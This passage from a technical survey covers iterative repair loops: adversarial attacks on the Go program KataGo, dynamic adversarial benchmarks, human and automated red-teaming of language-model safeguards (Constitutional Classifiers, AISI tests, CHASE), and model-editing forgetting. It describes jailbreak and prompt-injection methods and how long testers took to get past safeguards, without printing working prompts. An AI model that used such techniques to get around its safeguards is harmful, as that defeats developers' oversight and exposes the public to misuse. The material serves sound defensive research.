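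The repairs also seem to have weakened the program's ordinary play. The final program started as a copy of the 2022 network, but the 2022 network won 66 per cent of the games between them when each used 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

The third defence addressed a possible cause of the weakness. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points. In a forum discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), KataGo's developer compared this to a game of telephone, in which each point can pass a message only to its neighbours. Such a network might learn to judge groups by local features and fail on a ring that closes on the far side of the board.

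A transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play, and with 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top human professionals. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits without having trained against it. After further training, an adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. That adversary's total training, most of it against KataGo, used almost five times as much computation as the transformer's.

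Convolution is therefore not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. The type of network may still matter somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), a network with both convolutional and transformer layers resisted the cyclic adversary better than a purely convolutional one.

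KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026, and its main training run began using transformer networks for self-play a few weeks later. According to KataGo's update log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient, but the log includes no results against trained adversaries. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, so they could easily fail to reflect a weakness that all the networks share. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as one of the problems that are still difficult for Go programs.

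### Why the termination proof does not carry over

Go meets the double oracle algorithm's finiteness condition, but the limit of m + n − 1 rounds is far more than any computer could run. The game has about 10^172 possible positions, and a strategy has to specify a move for each position in which the player might have to move.

Go is easier than rock-paper-scissors in that optimal play does not require randomness, because the players take turns and both see the whole board. Some fixed strategy therefore achieves the best result that anyone can guarantee. Nobody knows whether a network of KataGo's size, with a practical amount of search, can represent such a strategy.

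The Go experiments also lack exact best responses. Adversary training serves as a falsifier, and the trained adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on the best opponent's. When training fails to find a winning strategy, the double oracle's stopping test is inconclusive, because a better response may exist outside the store. The error estimate is also invalid, because both of its bounds depend on exact searches.

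The double oracle algorithm solves a restricted game by computing the best mixture of all stored strategies. In the Go loop, Tseng and colleagues instead trained a single network in each round by gradient steps, mostly on self-play and games against the latest adversary. Choosing at random among the programs from all the rounds would not have defended against the ninth adversary, because it could beat every one of them.

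Tseng and colleagues suggest trying policy-space response oracles, a version of the double oracle algorithm that uses trained networks as approximate best responses. This would bring back the stores and the restricted game, but not the exact searches that the proof depends on.

They also suggest looking for attacks that require less computation, since defending against any fixed attack requires little. In their loop, each attack took an average of 568 GPU-days. At that rate, finding a thousand variants of the cyclic attack would take about 14 times as much computation as training the May 2024 network, and a thousand might not be enough unless the program began to generalise from one variant to the next.

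## Language classifiers tested by people over many rounds

For many language tasks, no program can check whether a classifier's answer is right, so people have to act as the oracle. They write inputs that fool the current classifier, engineers retrain it on those inputs, and people then try to fool the new version. Researchers call this loop *dynamic adversarial data collection* and the growing dataset a *dynamic benchmark*.

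Many of these experiments use natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a passage and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. In one experiment, workers wrote sentences that followed from a passage about the family of the physicist Michael Faraday. One worker, who only had to do this, gave the name of Faraday's mother. Another, who could earn a bonus for fooling a classifier, wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", and the classifier got it wrong.

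People are falsifiers, but the loop can stall even if they miss nothing.

### Annotators who find every error

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) assumes that the task is realisable and that ideal annotators find every input the current classifier gets wrong. Such annotators are an even better oracle than a verifier, which only has to return one counterexample.

In each round, the learner trains a classifier on a mixture that gives equal weight to the original data and to each earlier classifier's errors. The new classifier may get up to a share ε of this mixture wrong. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each input.

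If ε is 0, the learner is consistent and no classifier repeats an earlier one's error. Three rounds are then enough to make the majority vote always correct, because at most one of the three classifiers is wrong on any input.

If ε is above 0, errors can overlap, but three rounds still help. Suppose the original data are representative of the inputs that matter:

- The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all inputs.
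- The second trains on a mixture that is half original data and half errors of the first. It can be wrong on at most 2ε of either half, since that alone would use up its whole allowance. The two classifiers are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all inputs.
- The third can be wrong on at most 3ε of each part of its mixture. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with the first classifier and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second.

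The majority is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong on the same input, which happens for at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of inputs. For ε = 1 per cent, that is 0.11 per cent. If the original data are not representative, the bound increases by 8εd, where d measures how far the original data differ from the inputs that matter.

### An error that every classifier shares

Further rounds may add nothing. Suppose there are 800 equally likely inputs and ε is 10 per cent. Shirali and colleagues' construction then gives 20 classifiers, each of which is wrong on 20 inputs:

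| Round | Error shared by all rounds | Errors in this round only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | input 1 | inputs 2–20 |
| 2 | input 1 | inputs 21–39 |
| 3 | input 1 | inputs 40–58 |
| … | … | … |
| 20 | input 1 | inputs 363–381 |

The annotators report input 1 in every round, but always with 19 other errors, so it never makes up more than 5 per cent of the training mixture. The learner is allowed to get 10 per cent of the mixture wrong and can therefore keep getting input 1 wrong. In round 2, for example, the classifier is wrong on 2.5 per cent of the original data and 5 per cent of the errors from round 1, which comes to 3.75 per cent of the mixture.

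By round 21, the errors from round 1 have shrunk to a twenty-first of the mixture. A classifier that repeats all of them is wrong on 9.4 per cent of the mixture, which is still allowed. The loop can therefore keep cycling through the same 20 classifiers. All 20 are wrong on input 1, so no weighted vote among them can get it right. The majority was already right on the other 799 inputs after round 3.

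In general, the construction leaves an error of at least ε²/8, whatever fixed weights the designer gives the rounds. It works because the learner is not consistent; a consistent learner would have corrected input 1 in round 2.

The result is often summarised as showing that rounds after the third bring no provable benefit, which is true only of the error's order of magnitude. The bounds still allow later rounds to reduce the error considerably, since 11ε² is 88 times as large as ε²/8. The construction is also a worst case, so it shows that an imperfect learner could behave this way but not that gradient training does.

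Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop without people, using photographs and natural language inference. They kept only examples that one trained network had classified correctly, so that a perfect classifier was known to exist, and gave more weight to misclassified examples after each round. In 100 runs with photographs and 50 with sentences, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. Runs in which the early classifiers shared errors in the way the construction describes tended to end with a higher error (correlation 0.46 for photographs and 0.68 for sentences). The error rate of the vote in those early rounds was a poor predictor of the final error.

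One remedy is to weight each input separately instead of each round. AdaBoost, a classic method for combining weak classifiers, gives more weight to the inputs that the combined classifier still gets wrong. After t rounds, its error is at most

e^(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2).

For ε = 10 per cent, this falls below 1/800 after 21 rounds, so no errors would remain in the example above. But calculating the weights requires a sum over all possible inputs, which is easy for 800 inputs but impossible for all the sentences people might write.

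### When the labels are unreliable

The loop can also fill the training data with examples that nobody can classify. Suppose that 5 per cent of inputs are so ambiguous that their labels are random, and that ε is 1 per cent. Any classifier is wrong on half of the ambiguous inputs, which is 2.5 per cent of all inputs, while its errors on clear inputs make up at most 1 per cent. At least 71 per cent of the errors annotators report are therefore on ambiguous inputs. After one round, when reported errors make up half of the training mixture, at least 38 per cent of the mixture is ambiguous.

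Shirali and colleagues prove that ambiguous inputs can remain a large share of the collected data for a number of rounds proportional to their share of all inputs divided by ε. Much of the training then goes to fitting labels that are effectively random, and the learner may do worse on clear inputs. Ordinary data collection includes the same ambiguous inputs, but their share stays at 5 per cent.

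### A vote among votes

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a hierarchical design that treats the three-round process as a single learner:

1. Run three rounds and let the three classifiers vote.
2. Ask annotators for the errors of that vote, add them to the original data, and run three more rounds.
3. Do the same with the errors of both votes, and let the three votes vote.

The first vote is wrong on a share of inputs of order ε². On those inputs, each later vote is wrong with a probability of order ε, so the first vote and a given later vote are both wrong on a share of order ε³. Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which an error of ε³/2 remains, so the method cannot guarantee the error of order ε⁴ that squaring twice would give.

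The full upper bound for representative data is 543ε³. For ε = 1 per cent, the bound is 0.054 per cent, about half the bound for three rounds. For ε = 5 per cent, it is 6.8 per cent, which is higher than the bound for the first classifier alone. The hierarchical bound is lower than the three-round bound only when ε is below about 2 per cent, although the actual error may be much smaller than either bound.

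The design requires training nine classifiers one after another. Running the three groups at the same time would defeat the purpose, because the annotators might find the same errors in each.

### Twenty rounds of adversarial data

Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran the loop with people for 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), whereas most earlier studies had stopped after one to three. To make so many rounds affordable, they used only ten passages and asked workers to write many sentences about each.

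Wallace and colleagues compared three ways of collecting training data. One group of workers wrote sentences without seeing a classifier, a second tried to fool a fixed classifier, and a third tried to fool a classifier retrained after every round on all the data collected from that group. Each method produced 550 sentences a round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other workers labelled each sentence, and the researchers discarded those on which too many disagreed. This left about 7,000 sentences per method and removed much of the ambiguity that could otherwise have built up.

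For the final test, experts wrote about 1,000 new sentences on the same passages, without trying to fool any particular classifier. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, and adversarial data did better after that. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on sentences from the updated loop was right 84.4 per cent of the time and made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues considered them better value because accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off.

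The gain after round 4 does not contradict the theory, because the theory sets a worst-case limit, while the experiment compares two sources of data for a single classifier that was still far from perfect. Sentences from the updated loop grew more complex over the rounds, which suggests workers had to find new ways to fool the classifier.

The share of attempts that fooled the updated classifier fell over time, while the share that fooled the fixed one stayed roughly constant. The final classifier still got almost one in six of the experts' sentences wrong, compared with about one in 15 for people, so the falling share doesn't show that the loop was close to finishing. Wallace and colleagues stopped because accuracy had begun to level off, not because workers had run out of counterexamples.

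The benefit was also limited to the ten passages. On two standard tests with other texts, classifiers trained on any of the three datasets did about as well as the classifier from before the experiment.

### How long it takes to find a failure

When people still find failures after every repair, researchers can measure how long they take to find one. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* for a classifier that filters story continuations. Given three sentences of a story, a language model proposes a fourth, and the classifier must reject it if it introduces an injury to any character. A failure is a sentence that introduces an injury but is accepted by the classifier.

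The Redwood Research team started with about 166,000 labelled examples and added examples from three kinds of attack. Contractors first wrote about 1,500 training examples by hand. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased such examples to produce another 12,500. Finally, contractors wrote 4,900 more with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury.

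The table shows the average time that contractors needed to find a failure, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Search | Original classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones that nobody had found, and the loop does not seem to have oscillated.

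On ordinary stories, training against attacks made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a small improvement.

Doubling the search time is real progress, because it doubles the cost of an attack. But it does not mean that the loop is about to terminate. Suppose people find failures at random moments, on average one every T minutes. The probability of finding at least one in B minutes is then

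1 − e^(−B/T).

Someone who searches for an hour with the tool has a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure when the average search time, T, is 13 minutes, and a 90 per cent chance when T is 26 minutes. If ten further repairs each doubled T, the average search would take about 440 hours. Few people would search for that long, but a large enough group would still find failures, and once one person has published a failure, others can use it without searching.

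Longer searches also slow down the repairs. At 26 minutes each, collecting 4,900 counterexamples takes about 2,100 hours of work. At 440 hours each, it would take more than two million hours. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) notes that human-written adversarial datasets in general require a lot of work and still miss many systematic failures.

The measured time also depends on who is searching. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that one of the team's researchers later used the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.1 per cent. Finding this example took about 40 minutes, longer than the contractors' average, but the contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as injuries that the text only implies. Their instructions rewarded low classifier scores,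 not severe injuries.

The team had hoped for a system with no failures that anyone could find, and acknowledges that it fell well short. It gives several reasons:

- The classifier did not fit the adversarial examples. With an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, it labelled more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted examples in a held-out set as harmless, although most contained injuries. Only a much stricter threshold made it useful as a filter.
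- The team updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could keep repeating the same tricks.
- The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks instead of injuries. Search times would then rise for that style of attack and not for others.

The classifier was therefore not a consistent learner, and there were too few rounds to show whether further rounds would have kept increasing the search time.

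### Tests of deployed safeguards

More recent tests with people often concern chatbot safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations in which its models would help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report tests of four successive versions. They paid outside testers to look for a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions, and counted it as a serious failure if the model answered more than five in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

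| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Reply checked together with prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Check of the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The failure rate halved, stayed the same and then fell again, so there is no clear sign of diminishing returns, but the counts are too small to be sure. Even if the last version had been no better than the one before, testers would have found at most one serious failure about half the time.

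The changes between versions also make this an unusual repair loop. The second version addressed two kinds of attack that had succeeded against the first, but the later redesigns aimed largely to use less computation. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards partway through, and the classifiers protected different models. The first version blocked 0.07 per cent of ordinary traffic and the last blocked 0.05 per cent, so the improvement did not come from refusing more requests.

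In an estimated 1,736 hours, no tester found a method that made the last version answer all eight questions in that much detail. If testers find such methods at a constant rate, one can be 95 per cent confident that the average search takes at least 580 hours. The estimate of hours is uncertain. For an earlier test that used the same way of counting, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a range from 3,242 to 7,417 hours and says that the testers' own reports may have inflated these figures. A different group of testers may be much faster. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that made the third version answer all eight questions either, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

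In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 people attacked a small OpenAI model before and after it was trained to follow the right instructions when several conflict. Their success rate fell from 36 to 12 per cent of tasks, even though they made more attempts per task after the training (52, up from 33). The test included only one repair, so it cannot show whether a second would have helped as much.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long its experts take to find attacks on several companies' systems. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they needed ten minutes to get around one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. This was partly because a publicly known attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack. AISI found a method that worked across a wide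 range of harmful requests for every system it tested.

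## Language models edited one fault at a time

Retraining a language model after every wrong answer would take far too much computation. *Model editing* changes a small part of the weights to correct one answer while trying to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. In a repair loop, the editor is the learner and each reported wrong answer is a counterexample. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the usual requirements for an editor over a long sequence of edits. The model should give the new answer, give it to rephrased questions too, answer unrelated questions as before, and keep general abilities such as reasoning. If a new edit undoes an earlier one, an old failure returns, so forgetting can make the loop oscillate.

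### How one edit reaches other facts

Many editing methods build on ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a small two-layer network. Meng and colleagues scrambled the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle in Seattle, then restored the model's internal signals one at a time. Among the small networks, those in the middle layers did most to bring back the right answer when their signals were restored at the end of the name.

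ROME therefore treats one of these networks as a memory. Its first half turns the subject's name into a list of numbers, the *key* k. Its second half multiplies the key by a matrix of weights W to give the *value* Wk, which carries facts about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME does the following:

1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the keys to get k\*.
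2. Use gradient steps to find a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris".
3. Change W so that Wk\* = v\*, while disturbing the output for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution,

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where the matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, work out what this does to the rest of the memory. The output for any other key k moves by p × (v\* − Wk\*), where

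p = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*.

If p is 0.5, half of the correction leaks into the other fact. p is 0 only if the two keys are perpendicular after a rescaling that depends on C. At most n keys with n entries can be mutually perpendicular, and models store more facts than that. Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys in every layer of every model they examined, although most overlaps were close to 0 and larger models had less overlap. Small leaks can add up over thousands of edits.

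Overlap also matters when a model learns new facts by ordinary training. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), the overlap between new and old keys, measured before training, predicted which kinds of new facts would cause the most forgetting. Facts about random identifiers, whose keys hardly overlap with those of real names, lowered the model's score on old facts by at most four percentage points, even when there were a million of them.

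### Two lines that cross

ROME's last step is a *projection*, which moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy a linear condition, with distance measured by C. In a linear model with two weights, each setting of the weights is a point in a plane, and the settings that correct one answer form a line.

Suppose the lines for answers A and B cross at 60 degrees. Both answers are correct at the crossing. The model starts on line A, at distance 1 from the crossing, and each repair moves it to the nearest point on the other line. If the inputs have length 1, the error in an answer is the model's distance from that answer's line.

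| Step | Distance to the crossing | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Repair B | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Repair A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Repair B | 0.125 | 0.11 | 0 |

Each repair brings back a quarter of the error that the previous one removed, but halves the distance to the joint solution. The loop oscillates as it converges, and it terminates only if some error is acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.01, it stops after seven repairs.

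In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse this process for linear models with enough weights to fit each task in many ways. Gradient descent on a single task ends at the weights nearest its starting point that fit the task, so training on one task after another projects the weights onto each task's set of solutions in turn. For two tasks at an angle θ, each repair multiplies the distance to the joint solution by cos θ in the worst case.

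At 90 degrees the tasks do not interfere, so one repair of each is enough. At 5 degrees, halving the distance takes about 180 repairs, though the error at any moment is less than a tenth of the distance. Accordingly, Evron and colleagues find that intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one pass through the tasks, and small angles cause the most after many passes.

With more than two tasks, the order matters. If the model sees each task once, in an order chosen by an opponent, it can forget almost everything. If the tasks recur in a cycle or at random, the error on earlier tasks tends to zero. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) prove that a single pass in random order also prevents catastrophic forgetting if the sequence is long enough. However, their bound that holds for any number of weights halves only when there are sixteen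 times as many tasks.

### Lines that never meet

If the lines are parallel, no setting corrects both answers. Repairing either answer brings back the whole error in the other, so the loop alternates between the lines forever without converging. Theorists usually exclude this case. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025), for example, assumes that a single predictor solves every task.

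ROME can create such a contradiction even between compatible facts. Its key depends on the subject and not on the question, so an edit about where the Space Needle is and an edit about who designed it use the same key. Each edit assigns its own value to that key, and the later value replaces the earlier one. A single value might encode both facts, but ROME doesn't search for one.

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested sequences of edits with ROME and two related editors. With all three, the first edit did much worse when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes an editor designed for such cases. Its overall score on a Llama model with eight billion parameters fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 successive edits to 59.2 per cent after 40.

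Repairing a neural network one fault at a time can alternate between faults forever, even if a joint solution exists. Suppose a network has a single weight, and answer A is correct when the weight is 0 or 10, while answer B is correct when it is 1 or 10. A learner that starts at 0 and always makes the smallest repair moves to 1, back to 0, and so on, although 10 would correct both answers. This cannot happen in a linear model, because the settings that fix one fault form a convex set. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, show that convergence can fail this way with only four parameters and two tasks. They also prove that repairs converge under certain smoothness conditions if the network starts close enough to a joint solution.

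### Hundreds of edits, then millions

In the first long tests, reported in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters one fact at a time. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at other language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all its earlier edits and left it unable to do the other tasks or accept new edits. MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, lasted about 1,400 edits on the larger model.

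Some edits wrecked the model even when Gupta and colleagues applied them to an unedited model, and these edits changed the weights about 400 times as much as ordinary ones. This suggested a defect in ROME rather than damage accumulated from earlier edits. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) presented a corrected version that preserved the model's performance on other tasks over long sequences of edits.

AlphaEdit, from 2025, explicitly protects old knowledge. It collects the keys of a sample of facts in a matrix K₀ and allows only changes of the form ΔP, where P is a projection with PK₀ = 0. The outputs for those keys then stay the same, since (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. Within that restriction it minimises

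‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖² + λ‖ΔP‖².

The first term fits the new facts, the second penalises changes to the outputs for the keys K_p of earlier edits, and the third keeps the edit itself small. The sample of old knowledge therefore has a strict guarantee, but earlier repairs are protected only by a penalty.

AlphaEdit's developers tested it on up to 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) extended the tests to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the original one.

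| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Random guessing would score 50. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits had used up the directions P leaves free, but they cannot explain GPT-J's recovery, which may be a measurement error. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000. The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when the scores in the table were still almost perfect. The incoherence may come from a fault in the published code, but either way, an oracle that only compared the probabilities of two answers would have missed it.

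More recent editors can handle many more edits. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) presents RLEdit as the first to get past 10,000. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached two million in *UltraEdit*, and Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) refined that method into StableEdit in *More Edits, More Stable*. Ma and colleagues compared the editors on Llama 3 8B after 20,000 edits from each of three datasets. The figures are the percentages of edited questions the model answered correctly.

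| Editor | ZsRE | FEVER | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| RLEdit | 91.1 | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 95.4 | 85.7 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 97.9 | 88.9 |

RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit keep a running average and spread of the signals from which they compute each edit, rather than a list of facts to protect. They use the average and spread to centre and rescale every new edit. This removes the direction that all edits share, so successive changes to the weights stay small and nearly perpendicular. When Ma and colleagues removed this step from StableEdit, the score on another dataset fell from 78.9 to 39.1 per cent, the same as without any editing. They prove that interference between unrelated edits fades on average if the signals drift more and more slowly, but this does not guarantee that any particular edit is preserved.

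Faults still accumulate as the number of edits grows. StableEdit's score for Llama 3 8B on that dataset fell from 81 per cent after 17,000 edits to 72 per cent after 500,000. UltraEdit scored between 81 and 83 per cent on four models after two million edits, which leaves more than 300,000 wrong answers for each model.

These studies also do not establish what happened to the rest of the model. Gu and colleagues tested general ability after 20,000 edits, and Ma and colleagues after 30,000, and both found little loss. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) also covers mathematics and programming, but only up to 10,000 edits. Its editor preserved these abilities better than AlphaEdit did. For the models with two million edits, the main evidence is accuracy on supposedly unrelated questions, which rose from 27 to 78 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Although accuracy improved, the edits changed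 many answers they should have left alone. Perhaps they taught the model the style of answer that the test requires.

Other experiments show more directly how old faults return. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes edits that erase knowledge from small language models. The result depended on the order of the edits, and some erased knowledge came back when later edits removed something else. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, later edits kept changing the same small set of weights and gradually overwrote earlier edits.

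The long tests make each edit once and then count how many have survived. A repair loop would edit the lost facts again, and we can't tell from these counts whether it would ever end.

### Remembering earlier repairs

The two-line loop would terminate if every new repair had to leave earlier repairs exactly intact. Once answer A is right, the learner could move only along line A, so repairing B would take it straight to the point where the lines cross.

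The same holds for a linear model with n weights, even with infinitely many inputs, if the learner always satisfies every stored condition exactly. The current weights then also satisfy any condition that follows from the stored ones, so each counterexample must add an independent condition. If a joint solution exists, there can be at most n of these. If the lines are parallel, the learner cannot reach line B without leaving line A, so it reports the contradiction instead of hopping between them.

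The constraint makes the edits larger. When the lines cross at 5 degrees, the crossing is more than eleven times as far away as the nearest point on line B. A larger edit disturbs more of what the learner has not stored. AlphaEdit avoids some of this by penalising changes to earlier edits instead of forbidding them, but it gives up the guarantee. UltraEdit stores averages instead of individual edits, so it cannot check its old repairs, like the finite-memory learners in program synthesis.

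*Replay* is a looser form of memory in which the learner mixes old examples into the training data for each new repair. In the two-line example, training on both answers together moves the weights towards the crossing without undoing either repair. If the lines are parallel, the weights settle halfway between them and both answers stay wrong. The weights stop hopping between the lines, and the same two faults appear in the log every round, so the engineer at least knows where to look.

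Replay can work very well on small problems. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a tiny model that learned to add, reverse and sort digits, and to do modular addition, one task after another. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier ones. Training on these along with the new task eliminated forgetting without any stored original data. Stored counterexamples would be safer for a repair loop, because a model that has already lost a repair would generate the wrong answer and then train on it.

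But replay does not guarantee consistency, so the counting proof from program synthesis does not apply. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a network can still forget an earlier task if that task's signal is too weak relative to the noise. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that a large memory also makes new things harder to learn, because the old examples dominate training. The loop may then stop oscillating but get stuck on its latest counterexample.

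### Patches outside the weights

Some editing methods, such as WISE and GRACE, leave the original weights unchanged and store each correction in a separate memory, which the model uses when a question resembles a stored one. Gu and colleagues found that WISE kept general abilities relatively stable over 20,000 edits but was much less reliable at making the corrections. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 86 per cent on FEVER but only 41 per cent on ZsRE, where the unedited model scored 37 per cent. Such a memory also grows with every edit, and the model has to find the right entry each time it uses one.

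The simplest memory is a table that matches questions word for word. It cannot oscillate, because a patch for one question never affects another. It can hold two facts about the Space Needle that would conflict in ROME because they share a key. But each patch repairs only one wording. If ten words in a question each have five acceptable alternatives, there are almost ten million ways to ask it. The oracle can return these one after another as new counterexamples, so the loop can run practically without end.

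Wider patches shorten the stream of counterexamples. Suppose questions are represented numerically, and each patch covers every question within a distance r of the stored one. As long as the patches give correct answers, every new counterexample must be more than r away from all the stored ones. If the representations lie in a bounded region, the ball-packing argument limits how many patches the loop can add. But a patch wide enough to cover every way of asking where the Space Needle is may also cover the question of who designed it, and answer that question incorrectly. If the learner narrows the patch to correct this, some wordings it used to cover will fail again.

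## Language models trained against automated attackers

People can take hours to find a failure in a well-defended language model, which is too slow for training that needs thousands of examples. Developers therefore use a second language model to search for failures. This *attacker* writes prompts meant to make the model being trained, the *defender*, break its rules. A *judge*, often a third model, scores the defender's responses, and developers train the defender on the attacks that worked. The attacker usually learns from the same scores, so it improves too.

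There are two main kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* gets a model to give help that its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. A *prompt injection* gets a model to obey someone who has no authority over it. The injection is direct if a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect if the attacker's instructions are in material that an agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

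### Three rounds against jailbreaks

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran three rounds of this loop on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. A larger open model acted as the attacker, rewriting harmful requests. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for how convincing and specific the defender's reply was (0 for a refusal) and one for how well the reply served the original request. Adding the scores instead would have let the attacker earn points by changing the request into a harmless one that the defender would answer.

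The defender's training ran into a problem like the one that stalled Preciado's loop. The training method compares several replies to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the better ones. For most successful attacks, the defender complied every time, so every reply scored 0 and none was better than the others. After this stage, the defender still complied with 52 per cent of the attacks that had beaten the original model. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled more varied replies, picked the best refusals and trained the defender to imitate them. Where no sample was a refusal, another model wrote one.

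Each defender was tested on five published attack methods not used in its training. The harm score in the table ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific harmful reply.

| | Original model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's harm score on the five methods | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Success rate of the loop's own attacker | | 51% | 62% | 76% |
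| Harm score of that attacker's attempts | | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The attacker got past refusals more often in each round, but the replies it obtained became vaguer and less convincing. Counting only refusals would therefore have made the defender look worse each round.

Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret the shrinking improvements as a sign of convergence. The defender's score fell by 0.207, then 0.110, then 0.047, so the last decrease was 43 per cent of the one before. If that ratio held, all later decreases together would come to

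0.047 × 0.43 / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.035,

and the score would level off near 0.08, not zero. This is only an illustration, because four scores cannot establish a trend. The last score is also 71 per cent of the previous one, and a score that kept falling in that proportion would approach zero. In neither case would it reach zero in any round. Shrinking decreases are weak evidence anyway, since a score that cannot go below 0 cannot keep falling by equal amounts.

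The average also combines very different results. After three rounds, the defender still refused fewer than half of the attacks from PAIR, a method that revises its prompt after each refusal. On one set of translated requests, the harm score rose from 0.040 before any repair to 0.104. The experiment ended with a repair, so the loop's attacker never trained against the final defender. In the Go experiments, further training of the attacker exposed weaknesses in programs that had seemed repaired.

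The choice of training attacks made a large difference. When Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a defender only on PAIR's attacks, its harm score against PAIR fell by 87 per cent on one set of requests and 72 per cent on the other. But its average harm score across all five attack methods fell by only 29 per cent, compared with 43 per cent after one round of the full loop.

### Conversations with several turns

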